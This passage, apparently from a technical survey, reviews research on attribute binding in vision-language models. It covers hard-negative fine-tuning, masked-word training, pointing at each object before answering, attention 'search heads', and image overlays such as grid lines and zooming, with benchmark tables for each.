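| Wrong captions from a language model | 75.8 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 72.9 |
| The same captions with generated pictures | 79.0 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 74.5 |

Generated pictures improved the overall score, but they moved the two swap scores by less than three points, in opposite directions. The wrong captions may explain this, because the instructions to the language model included examples such as turning a red helmet into a blue one, which changes what is in the scene. Few of the resulting pairs would require the vision-language model to work out which object has which colour.

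The pictures also introduce a new shortcut, since every altered caption goes with a generated image and every original caption with a photograph. Patel and colleagues tested their model on items like its training data, using Winoground's scoring. Its group score was 64.3%, against 25.8% for NegCLIP, and they attribute part of this lead to spurious correlations in the data. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) argues that such pictures differ greatly from the originals, and instead uses pairs from image-editing collections, in which an instruction changes one detail.

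Another way to remove the wording shortcut is to vary the true captions as well. The method in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two pictures side by side and gives the result four true captions, some with the sentences in a different order, and one false caption. A change of order therefore no longer marks a caption as false.

### Richer captions and captioning

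DreamLIP trains on detailed machine-written captions without adding altered, false ones. According to Delisle and Perona, it also matches each short piece of a caption to the relevant part of the image. When captions mention more objects and attributes, ordinary batches contain more near misses, and the model can't use style to tell true captions from false ones because they all come from the same source.

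DreamLIP still scored below chance on CompoSET. Its best result is on ColorSwap, where the two captions in each pair swap colours between objects and each has its own picture. Its group score was 61.0%, against 8.7% for CLIP B/32, 14.0% for NegCLIP and 15.0% for CLoVe. Chance is 16.7%. The best of the 13 other dual encoders that Delisle and Perona list scored 45.0%. The two pictures in a ColorSwap pair differ in more than their colours, which may make the task easier. DreamLIP also has smaller patches and different training images from NegCLIP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions. Even so, this result is better evidence of colour binding than the results of any of the fine-tuned models.

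Captioning changes the signal more thoroughly, because predicting a caption word by word rewards binding even when no swapped caption is in the batch. Castro and colleagues describe two models from 2023, Cap and CapPa, that learned from captioning alone and did very well on ARO and SugarCrepe. But the probability that such a model gives a caption *t* for an image *v* has two parts:

$$
\log P(t \mid v) = \log P(t) + \log \frac{P(t \mid v)}{P(t)}
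$$

A captioning model's score for a sentence depends on how plausible the sentence is without any picture and how much support the picture adds. On ARO, a decoder that never saw the images also scored highly, so plausibility alone was nearly enough. Castro and colleagues point out that nobody ran this check for Cap and CapPa on SugarCrepe. Captioning models are also slow for search, because the decoder has to run on every pair of image and text.

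### Hard negatives for generative models

In November 2026, Ranjith Chodavarapu tested this kind of fine-tuning on generative models in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* The test, CompHall, has 2,860 questions about positions, colours, counts and part-whole relations. Each question offers a right answer, a near miss and a more distant wrong answer, so random guessing scores 33.3%. For "What color is the handle in the image?", the near miss is the colour of another object in the picture, if there is one.

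To test how well models could answer from the wording alone, Chodavarapu replaced every picture with a plain grey one. Six models still answered 500 part-whole questions with 66% to 95% accuracy. Under one version of the prompt, they did no better with the real images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 90.2% on the grey images and 83.2% on the real ones. A model can choose "a man wearing pants" over "pants wearing a man" without seeing the picture. On colours, by contrast, the real image added 22 to 39 points in the first three models tested.

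Scores on grey images can also mislead. On counting questions from another benchmark, models shown a grey image often answered "0", which was almost never right. They scored below chance as a result, so those scores don't measure how much the wording helps.

Chodavarapu fine-tuned three models with a loss that combines three terms. With *s*⁺ as the score of the right answer and *s*₁⁻ and *s*₂⁻ as the scores of the wrong ones,

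$$
L = -s^{+} + \frac{0.5}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \max(0,\; 0.5 - s^{+} + s_k^{-}) - 0.3\,\log\frac{e^{s^{+}}}{e^{s^{+}} + e^{s_1^{-}} + e^{s_2^{-}}}
$$

The first term makes the right answer more probable. The second is positive until the right answer leads each wrong one by 0.5, and the third raises the right answer's share among the three.

The score is the average log probability of the tokens. The first version of the program averaged over the whole sequence, but about 97% of the positions were image placeholders, which supplied over 99% of the loss. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore differed by only 0.004 on average, and training lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's counting accuracy on CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, from 63.1% to 12.6%. The corrected program scores only the words of the answer, which raised the average difference to 0.83.

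The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after training with the corrected loss, averaged over three runs. CV-Bench has two-choice questions about the positions of objects, and VSR has true-or-false statements about them, so guessing gives 50% on both.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5, CV-Bench | LLaVA-NeXT, CV-Bench | Idefics2, CV-Bench | LLaVA-1.5, VSR | LLaVA-NeXT, VSR | Idefics2, VSR |
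|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 56.1 | 61.7 | 77.1 |
| All four types | 60.8 | 85.9 | 69.8 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 76.1 |
| Positions only | 64.5 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 77.0 |
| Everything except positions | 57.6 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 75.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT's gain on CV-Bench is too large to dismiss, and it depends on both the pictures and the training questions about positions. Idefics2 gained less, and nearly half of its gain appeared without any training on positions. Little of the improvement carried over to true-or-false statements, where the largest gain was three points, for LLaVA-NeXT. Training on the other question types made LLaVA-1.5 answer "true" too often.

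These figures average over both orders of the two options. Before training, Idefics2 scored 68.5% in the benchmark's own order and 59.1% in the reverse. Fine-tuning removed this imbalance, so the model appeared to gain only 0.8 points in the benchmark's order, although it improved by six points on average. For LLaVA-1.5, the benchmark's order overstated the gain, which looked twice as large.

Chodavarapu also trained models only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", so that "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong options. LLaVA-NeXT still rose from 65.4% to 78.8% on CV-Bench's vertical questions, about two thirds of the gain from training on all positions. It did not improve on CompHall's own vertical questions, probably because it had learned to reject the words "above" and "below". Rejecting them hurts on CompHall, where the other options can be horizontal, but makes no difference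 on CV-Bench, where both options are vertical.

Accuracy on CompHall's colour questions, the type closest to the red square and the blue circle, fell from 73.3% to 72.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and stayed at 79.0% in LLaVA-NeXT. The hard negatives had no measurable effect in LLaVA-1.5. Training on the right answers alone raised its CompHall accuracy from 48.5% to 51.3%, and the full loss raised it to 51.5%. Chodavarapu did not run this comparison on LLaVA-NeXT, so it is unclear whether the hard negatives contributed to its 23-point gain or whether ordinary practice with questions about positions was enough.

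### Filling in hidden words

Li and colleagues' method, MACCO, trains CLIP to restore hidden attribute and relation words from the picture, which rewards binding without program-generated wrong captions. If the caption is "a [hidden] car and a [hidden] ball" and the picture shows a red car and a black ball, a model that detects only which colours are present would split its guess for the car evenly between red and black. Its loss for that word would be log 2, or 0.69, while a model that binds colours to objects could have a loss near zero.

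However, much of this training may not change the parts of the model that people use afterwards. The cross-attention layers that restore the words could learn to look up the car's colour in the patches without any change in the vectors that CLIP compares, and Li and colleagues discard these layers after training. The two restoration losses also train only the text encoder, because the researchers block their effect on the image encoder.

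MACCO raised accuracy on ARO's relation test from 58.7% to 73.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs raised it to 64.3%. MACCO's gains on attributes were small, and accuracy on ARO's attribute test was almost the same with MACCO added to NegCLIP (71.6%) as with NegCLIP alone (71.7%). On Winoground, MACCO's group score was 8.2%, below the original CLIP's 9.4%.

A benchmark from 2024 gives some support to the claim that MACCO learned meaning rather than wording. To pass an item with a picture of brown grass, a model must score both "brown grass" and "chestnut grass" above "blue grass". Random scores would pass a third of the time, or half the time if the two true captions always scored the same. On the items that reorder attribute-object pairs, CLIP passed 49.7%, the fine-tuned version 48.4% and MACCO 53.8%.

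Li and colleagues give two reasons why attributes are difficult. A colour or material occupies the same image regions as its object, so the two are hard to separate, while a relation such as "on" has a clearer geometric form. Models can also do well enough by detecting "red" and "car" separately. The second reason is well supported. The first fits less well with their own results, since MACCO scored 43.2% on What's Up, which tests only positions, compared with 41.8% for CLIP and 41.7% for guessing.

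*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) instead adds a second contrastive loss on the patch tokens, before CLIP merges them into one vector. The aim is to establish binding before the merge, which then only has to preserve it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, and the paper suggests this is because ImageNet rewards attention to the most prominent object, which conflicts with representing the whole scene.

### A test that could show learned binding

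A convincing experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on the same photographs and vary only the captions. One copy would train on true captions alone, one on captions with replaced words, one on captions with swapped attributes, and one on swapped captions that each have a matching picture. Each version would need several training runs, because single runs can differ by more than the gains being measured.

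Each test item would have two nearly identical pictures in which two objects swap attributes, with a caption for each picture. An item would count as correct if the two right pairings of picture and caption had a higher total score than the two wrong ones, which would cancel any preference for one caption or picture. The swaps should use colours and objects that training never swapped. Some true captions should be reworded so that unusual phrasing doesn't give the answer away. Changing a single colour in the same scenes would show how much of any improvement comes from better recognition. For generative models, the experimenters would also ask each question in both orders and with a blank image.

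One way to test whether near-miss captions teach binding is to compare copies of a model fine-tuned on swapped captions with a copy fine-tuned on true captions. If the swap-trained copies are better at matching two pictures to two captions that use the same words, but no better at detecting a change to a single colour, near-miss captions teach binding. If they do better only when each test item has one picture, they have learned to recognise altered captions. Each published study so far includes some of these controls, but none includes them all.

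## Does handling objects one at a time remove the errors?

Besides training with near-miss captions, another remedy is to have the model attend to one object at a time. If objects interfere because a network processes them together, this should stop the model from mixing up their features. The model should still be able to handle new combinations, because it can use the same representation of "red" for every red object.

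The toy attention score from the section on interference shows how this could work. There, a head looking for a red square among nine objects gave it a weight of only 0.62, because four of the others shared its colour or its shape. Suppose the model has just written down the square's coordinates, and the head adds a score of 3 for whatever is at that location. No other object is there, so the weight rises to

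$$
\frac{e^{4+3}}{e^{4+3} + 4e^2 + 4} = 0.97
$$

The code for red and for square stays the same.

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues warned against simply fine-tuning models on crowded scenes. They argued that if this removed the errors, it would be by replacing the compositional code, and the models would generalise less well. They saw serial processing as the most obvious way to avoid this, with object slots as an alternative that separates objects without processing them in turn.

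### Pointing at each object before answering

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One answered immediately, while the other first "pointed" at each object by writing its coordinates, shape and colour. In one training example, the question is whether the picture contains a grey F. The pointing answer begins `x1="4.3", y1="16.4", "shape": "T", "color": "gray"`, continues with the same four fields for a grey F, and ends with `[True]`.

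Each search picture held 50 letters in up to six colours. When the target was present, the other 49 letters were distractors that shared its colour or its shape. The 2,000 training scenes had at most one target each, drawn from six colour-shape pairs such as the grey F. The test used ten other pairs as targets. Both versions were almost perfect with a single target, but only the pointing version still did well when a scene contained more targets, up to 50.

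More targets should make the search easier, so Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the direct version had exploited regularities in the training scenes. For example, it may have learned to detect an odd letter out, and in a picture of 50 identical letters none is odd. However, this isn't a binding error. Binding matters most when one target is hidden among 49 letters that each share a feature with it, and in that case answering at once worked as well as pointing. Some of the test pairs, including the grey T in the example above, had also appeared in training as distractors, so they weren't entirely new. Every test scene that the paper describes contained a target, so the test couldn't show whether a model reports targets that aren't there, which is the error an illusory conjunction produces.

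For the counting task, the models trained on pictures of up to 10 coloured shapes and were tested on pictures of 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, even when the test pictures were more or less varied than the training pictures. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. One likely reason is that no correct answer in training was above 10, so the direct version only had to choose among a few numbers. The pointing version numbers its entries as it goes, so it only has to repeat the last number to give the total.

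Haputhanthri and colleagues also varied the format. Accuracy was highest when the coordinates came immediately before the description of the object, and lower when the description came first or dots replaced the coordinates, as one would expect if the written location helps the model retrieve the right features. A longer prompt did not fix the direct version.

On photographs, the pointing version again did better with 11 to 15 objects after training on up to 10, but both versions did poorly even with 10 or fewer.

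### Counting the points

*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two kinds of training in four open models, with a stricter test of new combinations. The training pictures showed either plus signs in six colours or white circles, squares, stars and triangles. The test pictures showed those four shapes in the six colours, 24 combinations absent from fine-tuning. With one to nine objects, the direct versions were right 93.0% to 99.8% of the time and the pointing versions 99.8% to 100%. New combinations therefore caused little difficulty for either kind of model, but each picture contained copies of only one object, so there was no different object to confuse it with.

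Larger counts were much harder. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 10 to 18 drawn shapes, and for photographs of 11 to 20 objects after training on photographs of up to 10. "Points counted" means a program counted the coordinates and ignored the total the model wrote.

| | Shapes, answer at once | Shapes, model's total after pointing | Shapes, points counted | Photographs, answer at once | Photographs, points counted |
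|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9 | 19.4 | 80.2 | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 8.8 | 33.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 30.2 | 72.2 | 92.2 | 12.6 | 16.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 18.8 | 31.0 |

Some models pointed correctly and then wrote the wrong total. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's total matched the number of points it had marked in only 21% of the pictures with 10 to 18 shapes. When Alghisi and colleagues gave the models the correct coordinates with a black picture, accuracy on familiar counts changed by less than two percentage points, so the models get the total from their own text and no longer use the image. Models trained with the letter X in place of each coordinate lost 60 to 91 percentage points on the larger counts, so the coordinates themselves are essential.

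Another of their tests requires binding more directly. The models had to count blue stars among up to nine distractors, which could include blue circles and red stars. After training on pictures with up to three distractors, the pointing versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed close to perfect. In the two other models, accuracy fell faster with pointing than with direct answering as distractors were added. Pointing therefore doesn't reliably prevent errors caused by similar objects, even after training.

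Asking a model to point usually makes it less accurate if it wasn't trained to do so. On the larger counts, InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 24.4%. But pointing raised the accuracy of Molmo, an open model that was trained to point, from 53.1% to almost 100% on one to nine shapes.

### Search heads in Molmo

A model could write a list of coordinates without attending to the objects in turn, because training supervises only the text. Haputhanthri and colleagues therefore examined the attention inside Molmo-7B as it pointed at objects in photographs. In each attention map, which gives the weight on each image position, they removed all weights below 90% of the largest and took the weighted average of the remaining positions as the centre.

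In the middle layers, this centre moved from object to object along with the written coordinates. The match was closest in layer 19.

To test whether the attention determines the coordinates, they took the attention map from when the model wrote point B and inserted it while the model was writing point A. They measured how much more probable B's coordinates became, using the same score as the patching experiments on position signals. The effect also peaked in layer 19, and most of it came from a small group of attention heads, which they named search heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has similar heads. Preventing even a few of them from attending to the image lowered its accuracy substantially, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not.

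The swaps also indicate that the model keeps a record of how far it has got. When Haputhanthri and colleagues inserted the attention for a later object, the model carried on from that object and skipped those in between. When they inserted the attention for an object it had already counted, it pointed there again but then resumed where it had left off. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports that without a stable record, a model can recognise each triangle when asked about it separately but still miscount the triangles because it loses track of which ones it has counted.

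These experiments are strong evidence that Molmo looks at the locations it points to, but they don't show that it assigns fewer colours to the wrong object. The pointing format would make this easy to check, because the model outputs a colour and a shape for every location.

### Splitting the picture or drawing lines on it

Less demanding methods change the image without changing the model. Campbell and colleagues tried splitting the image. Each of their 200 puzzles showed a source pair of coloured shapes and two candidate pairs. The model had to choose the candidate whose shapes were related in the same way as the source pair's, for example by having the same shape but different colours. The three pairs appeared either together in one image or in three separate images.

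When models had to report the colour and shape of every object, using separate images raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 85% to 100% and GPT-4o's from 97% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini Ultra 1.5 already scored 100% with one image. On the puzzle, GPT-4v rose from 91% to 99% but Gemini only from 56% to 60%, so Gemini's difficulty was mostly in comparing the pairs. Huang and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, in which splitting a grid puzzle into separate images reduced errors in describing its cells. In these tests the researchers knew where to divide the images, but a photograph of a crowded street has no such boundaries marked. Separate images may also give each object more patch tokens, which helps recognition as well as binding.

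Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four rows, and told the model to scan the rows in order. The table shows the results for two of the four models they tested. The search score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on pictures with and without the target, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. The description score counts the changes needed to correct the model's list of objects, so lower is better.

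| | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, lines | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat shapes | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Counting flat shapes (%) | 12.0 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 40.8 |
| Errors describing flat shapes | 1.94 | 1.62 | 8.12 | 7.39 |
| Errors describing rendered objects | 7.91 | 7.98 | 11.76 | 10.84 |
| Counting in photographs (%) | 29.8 | 35.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |

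Search and counting improved much more than description, although description is the task that requires a model to state which colour goes with which shape. One model, Llama 4 Scout, gave worse descriptions with the lines.

Some of the gain in counting also looks like an artefact. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 45%, 59% and 77% of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, but 41%, 13% and 10% of the time for 10, 14 and 18. The picture has four rows, and 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four, so the model may often have counted as if every row held the same number of objects.

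Numbering the rows also helped. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's counting accuracy was 31.6% with numbered rows, 19.1% with unnumbered rows and 16.9% without lines. A full grid made the descriptions worse than no lines. On every task, asking GPT-4o to think step by step about the unmarked picture helped less than adding the lines.

### Writing the structure out

A scene graph is a list of objects and the relations between them. For "some plants surrounding a lightbulb", it contains the triple (plants, surrounding, lightbulb). In *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, Bhattacharya (2026) used a grammar parser to extract such triples from Winoground's captions and gave them to models without further training them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's group score was 62.8% without the triples, 64.2% with them, and 66.0% when the model first selected the triples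 that fitted the picture and then judged the caption.

That is 13 more correct items out of 400, a small gain compared with the differences between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 27.5% to 20.3% when it received the triples, and Bhattacharya suggests that it relied on the listed words instead of the picture. The scores of CLIP and BLIP did not change. The method gave them an added number that depended only on the two captions. In the notation of the matching tests, such a number can change the caption bias *p* but not the matching term *r*, so it can't supply missing information about the picture.

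A model can also write out the contents of the picture. In *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026), the model inspects a puzzle with tools that crop the image and measure colours, and writes a structured record of objects, positions and rules. It then writes a program that solves the puzzle from the record without access to the image. This method raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 82.3% to 97.8% on a set of algorithmic puzzles such as mazes, and from 35.5% to 49.1% on a set of visual logic questions.

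Each object in the record has its own entry. Ordinary computer programs hardly have a binding problem for the same reason, as Hinton and colleagues observed in 1986. But separate entries prevent errors only if the record is correct. Solving mazes also takes a lot of computation, so the program may account for more of the gain than the separate entries do.

### Zooming, marking and reasoning

Many recent models can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. If zooming helps by removing competing objects, that would support the interference view. To separate the possible reasons zooming helps, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, collected questions that three open models answered wrongly at first and correctly after a zoom on the right region. They then tried to fix each failure with only part of what a zoom does.

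On two benchmarks of small details, enlarging the relevant region of the image, using only pixels the model had already seen, fixed 65% to 74% of the failures, depending on the model. Hiding everything outside that region without enlarging it fixed 23% to 38%, and hiding everything outside a randomly chosen region fixed 9% to 15%. Most of the benefit came from giving the object more patch tokens rather than from removing its neighbours. These questions concern small objects that the models had trouble seeing, so the result is weak evidence about objects that are clearly visible but easy to confuse.

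Gains from training with such tools are also hard to interpret. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that recent studies attribute most of these gains to improvements in the model's own ability, not to the images the tools return.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, gave nine models tools without any training. The models could place numbered tags on a picture and check the result, and in some conditions could zoom in or grey out objects they had counted. On drawings of up to 60 dots, tagging raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 36% to 50% but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 48% to 18%. GPT-5 mini placed its tags inaccurately and left most objects untagged. Even Flash-Lite did better, at 58%, when it reasoned in words without tags.

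The models that counted best hardly needed the tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted all of these drawings correctly when it answered directly, and 94% of them with tags. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 80% accuracy or better up to roughly 150 dots. Answering directly means only that the model returned just a number, since some of the models still reason out of sight. Counting dots also requires a model to keep objects apart, but not to match colours with shapes.

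Wick provides evidence that reasoning helps with combinations of features, though in the search for a red T it gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only four more correct answers on the 50 displays of 32 letters. In another test, all the letters were black, so only the arrangement of the strokes distinguished a T from the Ls. GPT-5.5 was right at least 96% of the time at every display size, but on displays without a T its reasoning grew from about 80 tokens for four letters to 422 for 32. Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors while using only three or four tokens per display. So working through a display at length can help, but the best models don't always need to do it in writing.

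Reasoning in text also differs from looking at the image again. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) found that models fell further behind people on tasks that take people longer. It attributes this to models reasoning step by step through words but not through the image. Pointing may help where ordinary step-by-step reasoning doesn't, because each coordinate directs the model's attention to a new place.

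### What serial processing costs

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained their models on answers that gave the location, colour and shape of every object. A program that draws the pictures can generate these answers automatically, but someone has to annotate the objects in photographs. The researchers doubt the approach would be feasible for a broad range of tasks, and ask whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer, could teach a model to attend to objects in turn without such examples.

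Long answers take time. One entry in their format is about 50 characters long, so confirming that a target is absent among 50 letters takes about 2,600 characters, while the direct version writes one word. *VisReflect* (2026) notes that cropping and zooming are also slow, since the model has to encode each new image. Errors also accumulate. If a model handles each object correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every object right in 86% of 15-object lists but only 61% of 50-object lists.

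None of these methods helps a search engine that compares captions with stored vectors, because that comparison has no step for handling objects one at a time. A photo library could instead run a generative model once on each picture to list its objects, then search the lists as text. The lists would keep each colour with its object but include only the properties the model wrote down.
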